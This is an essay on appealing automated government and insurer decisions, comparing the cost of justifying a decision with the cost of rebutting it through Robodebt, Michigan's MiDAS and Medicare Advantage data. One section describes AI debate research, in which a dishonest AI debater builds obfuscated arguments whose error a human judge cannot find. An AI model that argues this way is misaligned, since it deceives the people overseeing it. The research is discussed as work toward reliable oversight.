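# Contesting automated decisions when rebuttal costs more than justification

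## Automated decisions, statements of reasons and routes of appeal

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or in part. Public agencies use such systems to calculate benefits, issue fines and process visa applications; online platforms use them to remove posts and close accounts. A dispute about such a decision involves a decision-maker, a person affected and an adjudicator. The decision-maker is the agency or platform that issues the decision, whether a person or a machine produced it. The person affected is the individual subject to the decision, and the adjudicator is the reviewing officer, tribunal or court that rules on a challenge. Administrative law governs disputes with public agencies. It requires agencies to keep within their legal powers and treat people fairly, and it lets the person affected take a complaint to a series of bodies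 in turn. Platforms mostly write their own appeal rules, often on a similar pattern.

### Who decides and who writes

Officials use the word "automated" broadly. The Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a guide for civil servants who commission legislation, applies it to any computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision-making process. Its examples range from a system that makes the decision to one that only matches data or prepares a summary. For an appeal, it matters whether a person or the system reached the result, and which of them wrote the explanation.

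In a fully automated decision, no official looks at the case. Suppose a youth allowance ends at age 22. On a recipient's 22nd birthday, the payment system compares two dates, stops the allowance and sends a letter.

In other cases, software recommends a decision and a person signs off on it. A city council's software scores an application for rent assistance at 38 out of 100 and recommends refusal. A caseworker sees the score, agrees with it and signs the refusal letter.

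Sometimes a person also makes the decision and a machine writes the reasons. For example, a licensing officer reads a taxi driver's file, decides against renewal and types "refuse, references not convincing" into a language model. The model returns two pages discussing each reference, citing the licensing statute and weighing the driver's livelihood against public safety. The driver cannot tell from the letter whether the officer considered any of these points.

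Legal systems differ in how far they let agencies make decisions without a human official. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini compares national laws and reports that Germany permits full automation only where the law leaves the agency no discretion, while an Italian law of 2025 confines AI to a supporting role and makes a human solely responsible for the result. In Australia, a statute has to authorise any system that makes decisions. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, the statute also has to nominate a person, by position or title, who bears ultimate responsibility. This is usually a minister or a senior person in the agency. The law treats the system's decision as that person's, so a name at the foot of a letter is weak evidence that anyone read the file.

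Ferrari Zumbini divides administrative activity into human, automated and hybrid, where hybrid means that an algorithm makes a proposal and an official makes the final decision. The taxi refusal reverses these roles, since the official decides the result and the machine then produces the argument for it. The Australian guidance does not list drafting reasons among its examples of automation, but its definition seems broad enough to include it.

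### What reasons are for

A statement of reasons is the document in which a decision-maker explains a decision to the person affected. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) describes the statement in Australian practice as containing findings on the facts that matter, the evidence behind those findings, and the reasons for the result. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about Australian federal agencies, adds that the statement would typically explain why the agency preferred this decision to the alternatives, show that the agency had the power to make it, and list the ways to challenge it. A printout of the system's result is not enough. In an example from Ferrari Zumbini, an online system answers an application with only "You are not entitled to the bonus". Nearly all the legal systems in the comparison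 would treat that refusal as unlawful.

The duty to give reasons comes mostly from statute. *Public Law Essentials*, a guide by the law firm Clayton Utz, notes that the common law imposes no general duty to give them. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Administrative decisions* (2025) explains that when Australia's federal tribunal can review a decision, legislation requires the agency to notify the people whose interests the decision affects, and they may then ask for reasons.

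Reasons help the person affected decide what to do next. A tenant who learns that the council refused help because her receipts covered only four months knows what else to send. She may also see that the council is right and decide not to appeal. *Giving reasons for decisions*, published by the Northern Territory Ombudsman in Australia, lists helping people decide whether to seek review as one of the purposes of reasons.

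Having to write a statement of reasons also disciplines the decision-maker. The BC Ombudsperson's *Quick Tip Reasons*, guidance for officials in British Columbia, asks for reasons that show the official understood the issue, considered all the relevant evidence and applied the criteria to the facts. An official who has to write this out may discover while writing that the evidence does not support the conclusion. But this depends on the official doing the work before the letter goes out, and a language model can supply every part of a good statement of reasons to an official who has done none of it.

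Reasons also let a tribunal or court compare each finding with the file and each step with the statute. This works well only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. A justification written afterwards can pass this check and still reveal nothing about how the agency reached its decision. Courts differ on whether to accept such justifications. Ferrari Zumbini reports that English law, and American law in part, allows an agency to add reasons once litigation has begun, though the line between clarifying old reasons and adding new ones is blurred. An Italian court would still annul the decision, because it reviews the decision as it stood when the agency issued it.

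The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that automated systems keep an audit trail, a record of the path from rules and facts to result. Officials may edit the letter to make it clearer but should not be able to alter the trail. A fully automated decision can leave such a record, but the licensing officer's one-line instruction leaves very little record of how the result was reached.

### The usual route of appeal

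Routes of appeal vary in name and detail from country to country. In Australia, for example, the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* describes the whole route for welfare payments. The Council is a federal advisory body on administrative law. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, makes the original decision.

| Step | Who brings evidence | Who pays | What the adjudicator may change | Does the decision take effect meanwhile? |
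|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency; the person affected too, if the agency invites a response first | The agency | Nothing, as no adjudicator has the case yet | Yes, from the date it sets |
| Internal review | The person affected adds to the agency's file | The agency; applying is free | The whole decision | Usually, unless the agency agrees to wait |
| Merits review (tribunal) | The person affected; the agency supplies its file | No fee in welfare cases; each side bears its own costs | The whole decision | Usually, unless the agency or tribunal grants a pause |
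| Judicial review (court) | Seldom anyone, since the court works mainly from the existing record | The applicant pays a fee, with exemptions; the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs | Legal errors only; the case normally goes back for a new decision | Usually, unless the court orders a pause |

Appeals depend on notice, because people cannot challenge a decision without knowing that it exists and where to apply. According to Lyons and colleagues, best practice is to warn people before making an adverse decision and hear their response. Practice has fallen short of this. Witnesses told parliamentary committees and the royal commission on Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated welfare debt scheme, that people received inadequate reasons and conflicting information about their review rights. The Administrative Review Council recounts that some applicants asked for a formal review but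 were refused or given an informal reassessment instead.

At internal review, an officer of the same agency who had no part in the original decision looks at the case again. No statute limits how long this may take, but Services Australia aims to finish at least 70 per cent of formal reviews within 49 days. National Legal Aid's *Submission to Administrative Review Council Social Security Inquiry* (2025) reports that some have taken years and proposes a limit of 90 days. Basic Rights Queensland, an advocacy organisation, describes people who go months without income while they wait. Both organisations act for claimants, so they see the cases that went badly. It is hard to say how typical those cases are, because the agency publishes no figures on the outcomes of internal review or the time it takes.

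Britain has a comparable stage, mandatory reconsideration, which a claimant must go through before appealing a benefit decision. The Administrative Justice Council's *Digital Reform and the Tribunal User Experience in the Modernised Tribunal Service* (2026) describes how, once the appeal arrives, the department's case managers prepare the file of documents, reassess the decision again and sometimes offer the claimant a different one. If she accepts, the appeal lapses, though she can appeal against the new decision.

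In merits review, an adjudicator decides the facts and law afresh and can replace the original decision. In Australia the Administrative Review Tribunal does this, and welfare claimants can use it twice. At the first review the claimant is usually the only party, because the department takes part only if it asks to or the tribunal requires it. At the second review the department appears as the opposing party, often after a conference or mediation. Ian Callinan, a former High Court judge who examined the system in 2019, thought that a second tier might discourage care at the earlier stages. In submissions to parliament, others responded that vulnerable people who struggle to present their evidence need a second chance to correct a decision. The government kept both tiers.

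Some evidence supports that answer. Welfare applicants were the group most often without a lawyer in the tribunal's predecessor. In Britain, advisers told the Administrative Justice Council that appellants had little idea what evidence to submit or how to present it. The Council did not interview appellants, so it may have missed people who managed well alone.

The predecessor tribunal received 4,741 applications for first review of welfare payment decisions in 2023–24, and according to Services Australia, the number of decisions changed was 49 per cent of that total. In the previous three years, the share was between 23 and 26 per cent. Some of the 2023–24 rulings concerned a method of apportioning income that turned out to be unlawful, which probably explains part of the increase. In the same year, the agency processed about 3.7 million claims, or roughly 780 for every application to the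 tribunal. This ratio is crude because people also seek review of debts and cancellations, but it shows how few cases reach the tribunal. An overturn rate (the share of decided challenges in which the original decision changes) describes only those few cases, so it does not show how many unchallenged decisions were wrong.

Time may be one reason for the small numbers. In 2023–24, the median first review took 15 weeks and the median second review took 21. With an internal review that just meets the 49-day target, a claimant who goes through all three would wait about 43 weeks.

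In judicial review, a court checks whether a decision was lawful or reasonable, usually without deciding the case afresh. An Australian welfare claimant reaches the Federal Court through an appeal on a question of law, which serves much the same purpose, and can now appeal there directly after the first tribunal review. If the court agrees that the tribunal misread the statute, the claimant normally gets a new decision, which may go against her again.

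### Burden of proof and deference

Adjudicators often have to rule without knowing what happened. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the facts are not established. Deference is the weight an adjudicator gives to the decision-maker's view because the decision-maker has the authority to make the decision or knows the subject better.

In a hypothetical case, an agency demands that a former student repay 3,000 dollars of study allowance because its database shows that she left her course in March. She says that she stayed until June. The college has closed and its attendance registers are gone. She has a letter from a former teacher that supports her account, and the agency has its database entry. The adjudicator finds the two equally convincing.

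On the same evidence, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof and whether the adjudicator defers to the agency. If the agency bears the burden, she owes nothing, because it has failed to show that she left in March, but if she bears it, she owes 3,000 dollars, because she has failed to show that she stayed. If the agency bears the burden but the adjudicator defers to it, the adjudicator asks only whether a reasonable official could have believed the database rather than the letter. A reasonable official could have, so the debt stands even though the burden was on the agency.

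Courts have decent reasons to defer to agencies. Parliament gave the decision to the agency, and a judge may know less than its specialists about, say, an environmental assessment. Courts have traditionally left technical judgements alone unless they were plainly unreasonable or unreliable, as Ferrari Zumbini explains. When software makes the assessment, the judgement is in the code, where a court has more trouble examining it. Some legal systems respond by testing the algorithm for logic, consistency and arbitrariness, as they would test an official. Deference also makes well-written reasons more important, because an adjudicator who asks only whether the result was reasonable will rely largely on the agency's explanation.

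### When reasons cost almost nothing

None of the legal systems in Ferrari Zumbini's comparison exempts machine-made decisions from challenge. But contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong, is harder to secure than a formal right to challenge, because a person may not know what to argue or may lack the information that would prove the error.

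The appeal route developed when an official had to spend time on every set of reasons. That time made up most of the agency's justification cost, the cost of producing a decision with reasons that look sufficient, and it limited how many reasoned refusals an agency could issue. Software removes most of that limit. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel already lists making many inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation, and a language model can now write two fluent pages of reasons for each one.

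Little has changed for the former student. She still has to find the teacher, obtain the letter, meet the deadline and wait for most of a year, perhaps while the agency collects the debt. Her rebuttal cost is the time, money, records and strain it takes to show that a decision is wrong. A language model may help her write the appeal, but it cannot recover the college's registers. The question is what happens to this route of appeal when producing reasons takes almost no time or money but rebutting them still takes both.

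## The cost of justifying a decision and the cost of rebutting it

Whether an appeal corrects a wrong decision depends partly on how much the appeal costs each party. A decision-maker can save money by leaving errors uncorrected, even if it doesn't intend to cheat anyone.

### Three costs

The cost of justifying a decision is separate from the cost of checking whether it is right, and an agency can skip the check. In the former student's case, the agency could cite its database entry at almost no cost without ever contacting the college.

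Rebuttal cost includes the strain of contesting a decision, even though strain is hard to price. It does not include the loss that the decision itself causes. Adjudication cost is what the adjudicator spends to work out who is right, such as the hours a tribunal member takes to read the file, hear the parties and write a ruling.

The relevant cost for all three is that of one more case. An automated system may cost millions to build, but each additional notice then costs very little. Each recipient's payslips and dates are different, so the ten-thousandth person to receive a notice has as much work to do as the first. The exception is when every notice has the same flaw, as in Robodebt, where one test case could in principle settle thousands.

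### When an appeal is worth making

An appeal makes financial sense when

chance of winning × amount at stake > rebuttal cost.

Suppose a notice wrongly demands £1,000 and rebutting it costs £400. Someone who puts her chance of winning at 60 per cent would save £600 on average by appealing, so the appeal is worth making. At 30 per cent she would save only £300, which is less than the appeal costs, so she does better to pay. At 40 per cent, appealing and paying cost her the same on average.

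The notice is equally wrong in both cases. Only her confidence differs, and the agency's reasons affect it. Two fluent pages citing the statute could lower her estimated chance of winning from 60 to 30 per cent without making any sound argument, and would also give her more points to answer. If the error were £300 instead of £1,000, a £400 appeal would not be worthwhile even if she were certain to win.

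Some rebuttal cost is useful, however. A person whose notice is correct may still have a 10 per cent chance of winning by luck, which is worth £100. If appealing were free, she might as well try, and weak cases would fill the adjudicator's list. If it costs £400, she won't appeal, but someone with a wrong notice who is confident of winning still will. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gives this kind of sorting as a reason to have appeals. Litigants have information about errors that the legal system lacks, and appeals use it cheaply because the higher tribunal hears only some of the cases. The sorting fails when the cost is so high that people with wrong decisions don't appeal either.

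### When checking is worth the money

Suppose an agency sends 100,000 of these notices, and 20,000 of them are wrong by £1,000 each. A proper check costs £60 per notice, or £6 million in total, and catches every error. Each appeal costs the agency £900 to prepare the file and pay for the adjudicator's time. For simplicity, suppose only people with wrong notices appeal.

| Appeals | Share of wrong notices | Cost of appeals to the agency | Cost of checking every notice | Cheaper for the agency |
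|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | £0.9 million | £6 million | Not checking |
| About 6,700 | 33% | £6 million | £6 million | Equal |
| 12,000 | 60% | £10.8 million | £6 million | Checking |
| 20,000 | 100% | £18 million | £6 million | Checking |

With 1,000 appeals, the agency saves £5.1 million by not checking. If 600 of those appeals succeed, 19,400 people still pay £1,000 each that they do not owe, and the appellants spend £400,000 in total. The people affected lose £19.8 million, none of which the agency includes in its comparison.

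The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the tribunal has its own budget and the agency bears only £400 of the £900, checking saves the agency money only above 15,000 appeals. If checks catch only half the errors, they prevent only half the appeals, and the break-even point doubles to about 13,300. If only 5,000 notices are wrong, checking every notice costs more than it saves, even if everyone who receives a wrong notice appeals.

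The agency in the example does not have to check every notice. A random sample of 500 would cost £30,000 and show that roughly a fifth were wrong. If the errors had a common cause, such as a faulty data match, repairing it might cost far less than £6 million. An agency can therefore learn its error rate cheaply, but when few people appeal, it has no financial reason to do so.

### How this differs from related ideas

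Secrecy is a separate problem, although it makes this one worse. The former student knows which database entry is wrong, but she has difficulty proving it because the college's registers are gone. If the agency also hid the entry, rebutting it would be even harder because she would have to guess what to answer.

The cost difference is also distinct from unequal power. An agency that can take money from someone's wages has power over them even if an appeal costs little. The cost difference can arise between equals, as it does between the evenly matched debaters in the AI research below.

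Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public policy, use the term "administrative burden" for the costs of learning about a programme, complying with its rules and coping with the stress of dealing with the state. Rebuttal cost is one such burden, but the term also covers the work of applying for a benefit. It describes only the citizen's side, while the argument here depends on comparing the citizen's cost of rebutting a decision with the decision-maker's cost of justifying it.

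The legal scholar Marc Galanter divided the parties to lawsuits into "one-shotters", who seldom litigate, and "repeat players", who do so often, according to the summary in Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead*. Repeat players learn from one case to the next. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) gives the example of a manufacturer that expects challenges to one of its parts, pays for research to defend it and adapts its legal strategy over a series of cases. It may also get to know the judges and clerks. An agency has these advantages too, but even in its first case, giving its reasons would cost less than rebutting them. Lempert, in *A Classic at 25*, objected that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important in litigation.

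The closest popular version of the idea is a 2013 remark by Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People can ignore most nonsense, but an official decision takes effect unless someone rebuts it. Rebutting it may take a lot of work even when the official reasoned carefully from a bad record.

### Obfuscated arguments in AI debate

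Researchers who want to supervise powerful AI systems have studied a formal version of this problem. In AI debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question too hard for a human judge. They break the answer into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the judge can decide. Researchers hoped that a false answer would always contain a false step, and that the honest debater could lead the judge to it.

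Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people played the debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that the number has prime factors, but finding them is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing first that there is no prime factor below some value X and then that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these steps is false but cannot tell which without factoring the number.

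Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might see through this particular trick, because factoring is so plainly harder than the test. They had more trouble with physics questions. In their recipe for an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater asserts a related claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the answer follows from the claim, and repeats the process many times. Almost every step that the judge checks in the resulting long argument is correct. The judge cannot simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long and a single error can also invalidate them.

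One response is to change who has to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator only states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then has to pick a subclaim whose estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of 20 subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 5 per cent chance of being false. The prover cannot find an estimate that is far off, so it gains almost nothing from having hidden the flaw. Under the older rules, the opponent would have to find the false subclaim.

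This protection means that an honest prover with a correct argument can count on winning only if the argument is stable, that is, if small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being flipped, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. (An earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which led to an error in the main theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected.) The protection also requires keeping the number of subclaims at each step small, because the estimator's workload grows exponentially with that number.

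*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems and a clear example of stability. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a question support it. If a debater says that two-thirds of them do, when in fact no more than half do, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who checks one of her supporting papers at random has at least a one in four chance of catching a false one (1/6 divided by 2/3), and ten independent picks would catch her about 94 per cent of the time. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false one is enough to overturn it, and her opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new protocol, the opponent can instead point out that the argument is too fragile, and the debater loses.

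In an appeal, a refusal that depends on all fifteen of its findings being correct resembles the 50 papers. An adjudicator who checks three of the findings will probably find nothing wrong. Administrative law has no general rule against such fragile arguments, and one would be hard to write, because many correct decisions depend on a single fact, such as whether an application arrived before the deadline.

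The comparison fails on evidence, because these models assume that a human judge can settle any claim that is small enough. The former student has already reduced her dispute to one small claim, the month she left, and still cannot prove it. Debate research therefore accounts for the work of finding an error but not the work of proving it. The work of finding errors will matter more as letters of refusal get longer.

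### Do high costs keep people from appealing?

The worked example suggests a general argument against low-cost automated decisions. When rebuttal costs a lot, few people appeal, so errors go unchallenged and the decision-maker has no reason to check for them. Each step is plausible, but appeals can also be rare for reasons other than cost.

From October 2013 to August 2015, the computer system of Michigan's unemployment agency, MiDAS, issued findings of fraud, many of them without human review. Northern Express describes the case of one claimant, Martin, who had a part-time job. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer had reported what she earned in each week, the figures did not match, and the system recorded fraud. It took her a year and a half to win her case, and she learned the details of the claim against her only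 at the end. Another claimant, Patterson, hired a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes. Michigan Public (2015) reported that a judge found no evidence of fraud.

The sums at stake were higher than these costs. According to Government Technology, Michigan charged penalties of four times the sum in dispute, the highest in the country. Someone accused of wrongly taking $3,000 in benefits could therefore owe $15,000, including repayment. If a lawyer cost $2,000, an appeal would be worth making with any chance of winning above about 13 per cent. The actual chance was much higher, since adjudicators upheld the fraud finding in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). On the simple cost condition, nearly everyone the system wrongly accused should have appealed.

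Few people appealed MiDAS fraud findings. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports 4,955 fraud cases resolved by appeal and 62,784 in which nobody appealed, so about 7 per cent went to appeal. Open Minds cites one explanation, the state auditor's finding that the agency had not notified people properly, so they missed the deadline. Others may not have had $2,000 to spend on an appeal, or may not have known how good their chances were. Poor notice probably explains much of the low appeal rate, so the MiDAS case does not show that the cost of rebuttal alone kept people from appealing.

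Better evidence for the cost condition comes from American health insurance. Medicare is the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and Medicare Advantage is the version that private insurers run. These insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Both staff and software make these decisions, and the published figures do not separate the two. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives results for three kinds of care after a hospital stay.

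| Type of care | Average payment per stay in traditional Medicare | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

People appeal more often, and win less often, when the care is worth more. The cost condition would produce this pattern, because a larger stake makes an appeal worthwhile even when the chance of success is lower. The figures suggest that people respond to the stakes, but three kinds of care are too few to prove that the cost condition explains the pattern, and the patients and medical criteria differ between them.

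### Do few appeals leave errors standing?

A small number of appeals could also mean that an agency makes few mistakes. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of an appeal itself improves decisions, because adjudicators avoid making decisions they can predict would be appealed. Appeals are therefore rare both when decisions are good and when people have given up on challenging them, so someone has to examine the unchallenged decisions to tell which is the case.

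Michigan did so, and in a first batch of 22,427 cases state reviewers found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Some later works, including *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), apply this figure to everyone the system accused, but the full review found a lower rate. Among the cases without an appeal, the agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. In total, about 44,000 wrong findings of fraud, 70 per cent of these cases, had stood because nobody appealed.

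The agency adds that in most of these reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They may still have owed the original sum, but they did not owe the penalty, which was most of the bill.

The overturn rate was a fair indication of how many other findings were wrong in Michigan, where appeals overturned about 92 per cent of fraud findings and the agency's review reversed 70 per cent of the rest. In Medicare Advantage it would have been badly misleading. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year, 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those. If the same share of the unchallenged denials were wrong, there would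 be another 2.9 million wrong denials.

A random sample gives a much lower estimate. The inspector general of the US health department took 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and had coding experts and doctors review the eligible ones. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) reports that 13 per cent of denials were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. The 2024 figures cover a different year and different insurers, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between 13 and 81 per cent.

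One reason for the gap is that people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Another is that appeals can bring in new evidence. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked the documents to justify the treatment, in which case the insurer's denial was reasonable when it was made and the reversal was also right. The Michigan agency makes a similar point about facts that come out at hearings.

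But the random sample also supports the claim that errors stand. In 13 per cent of the denials, the case met the rules. Insurers reversed some of these within three months, equal to 3 per cent of all denials, and left about three-quarters in place. Every wrongful denial in the sample that someone appealed was reversed.

### Do uncorrected errors remove the reason to check?

In Michigan, errors seem to have brought in money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state's fund for unemployment penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Some of that money came from people who had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that agency officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before they ended fully automated decisions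 in August 2015. The penalties gave officials no financial reason to hurry, though none of this proves that they kept the system running for the revenue.

The pressure to review the decisions came largely from outside the appeals process. A member of Congress, Sander Levin, called for a review of every case, and state legislators and the US Department of Labor were also involved. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The worked example leaves out such costs. A decision-maker that expects an audit or a scandal has a reason to check its decisions even if nobody appeals, although the audit or scandal may come years after the decision.

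Medicare Advantage insurers face a more regular form of pressure. If an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a reversal there harms the plan's public quality rating. Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act have no such automatic review. In 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43 per cent in the marketplaces, as KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found. The inspector general has suggested that the automatic review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at the first appeal. (The 67 per cent covers only standard requests to six large insurers, so it does not show a fall from the previous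 year's 80.7 per cent.)

Insurers can review appeals more carefully without making better initial decisions. They overturned 95 per cent of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, and the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* raises the concern that many of the 82 per cent of denials that nobody appealed were also wrong. KFF suggests that insurers may expect few appeals and concede those few to avoid the independent reviewer. Conceding costs an insurer little, since it pays only for care that it may have owed from the start.

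In the worked example, an agency that conceded every appeal immediately might spend £50 on each one instead of £900. Checking all the notices would then save money only if there were more than 120,000 appeals, which is more than the number of notices. Making appeals easy to win can therefore give the agency less reason to get its other decisions right. National figures for Medicare Advantage are consistent with this. Insurers have overturned more than 80 per cent of appealed denials in every year since 2019, yet they denied a slightly higher share of requests in 2024 than in 2022.

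## Who has to prove the facts: Robodebt

Australia's welfare authorities also lost many appeals without changing how they made decisions. Robodebt was an automated scheme, begun in 2015, to recover benefits the government believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services (now Services Australia), which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, operated the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind it. ("The department" here means either one.) According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. To clear themselves, they had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights, often years earlier.

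### From tax records to debts

Australians who work part-time or casually while on benefit report their income each fortnight, because it can reduce their payment for that fortnight. Their employers separately report their pay to the tax office. The department was already comparing the two sets of records by computer before Robodebt. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, describes what happened when they disagreed. A compliance officer reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. (Emilios Kyrou is the judge who heads the tribunal that now reviews welfare decisions.)

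Robodebt removed the officer's review. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a federal corruption investigation, sets out the steps that replaced it. The system took a person's annual income from tax office data, divided it equally across the year's fortnights and compared this average with the income the person had reported. Where the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the gap. From September 2016, it did this through an online platform. If the person did not reply, or the explanation did not satisfy the department, it assumed an overpayment and demanded the money. It also assumed the person was at fault and added a 10 per cent "recovery fee". Kyrou says that in most cases the whole process ran online without human involvement.

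The department then deducted repayments from current benefits, took tax refunds, or sent debt collectors after people who had not responded.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many recipients were students and casual workers whose hours varied. In December 2014 the department's lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with social security law, which based payments on a person's actual income in each fortnight. The government went ahead without changing the law. A cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015 based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

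### What a recipient had to prove

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost her job and spent the other 13 fortnights of the tax year on benefits with no income. She correctly reported zero income for each fortnight on benefits. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, so the system assigns A$500 to every fortnight. Suppose also that the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, which is simpler than the real rules.

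| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Correct cut in benefit | None, as she received no benefit | A$0 |
| Cut based on the average | None, as she received no benefit | (500 − 100) × 0.5 = A$200 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$2,600, and the 10 per cent fee raises the demand to A$2,860. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but this doesn't reduce the debt because she was not receiving benefits then.

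Suppose a man earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year, was on benefit for the same 13 fortnights and reported no income. He really was overpaid A$2,600. His tax record also shows A$13,000, so the department's evidence does not distinguish him from her.

To show that she was not in his position, she needed several things:

- The request had to reach her. AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* recounts that Centrelink sent crucial letters to out-of-date addresses, and that the online platform for challenging debts had persistent flaws.
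- She had to work out that the A$500 was an average, since nobody had ever paid her that amount.
- She needed payslips or bank statements showing when her employer had paid her. The department pursued debts as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so in 2016 these records could be more than five years old.
- If she had lost them, she needed an employer that was still in business and willing to help.

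Thirteen payslips of A$1,000 would account for her whole annual income and prove that she had earned nothing while on benefit. If she could find only ten, A$3,000 would remain unexplained, and she would struggle to prove that she had not earned it in the later fortnights.

One payroll record from the employer would have settled the matter. The department had legal powers to ask for it, and its officers had used them before. Under Robodebt they stopped, and recipients had to get the records themselves without those powers.

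### Why successful appeals changed nothing

Recipients who appealed often won. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then heard welfare cases, made 431 first-tier decisions that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it, so roughly four out of five questioned it. Some tribunal members held that the debts were unlawful, while others found only that the department had not shown its calculation to be accurate.

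These 545 decisions are few for a scheme of this size. Even if Robodebt had wrongly accused only 200,000 people, fewer than 3 in 1,000 would have obtained a ruling on averaging.

Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, made one of the clearest rulings in March 2017. He had ordered the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and in its written submissions it left two of his questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that an average of annual tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. The department had to prove that a debt existed, however little evidence the recipient produced.

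The department decided it had no grounds to challenge the ruling but kept using averaging. It could do so because a first-tier win cancelled only one person's debt. The hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, so the next recipient had no way to learn of them. Australian government agencies must act as "model litigants", which includes dealing fairly with the other side. Kyrou says this obliged the department to tell the tribunal about Carney's decision in later cases, but it never did. The department defended its position by pointing out that not every tribunal member rejected averaging. Members were probably slower to agree because they could not read each other's decisions, so the lack of publication may have prolonged the disagreement the department relied on.

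If the department had appealed, the case would have gone to the second tier, where the tribunal usually published its decisions. The department's lawyers advised that the adverse rulings contained no legal error to appeal against. Another reason not to appeal, given in a May 2018 recommendation on one case, was that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

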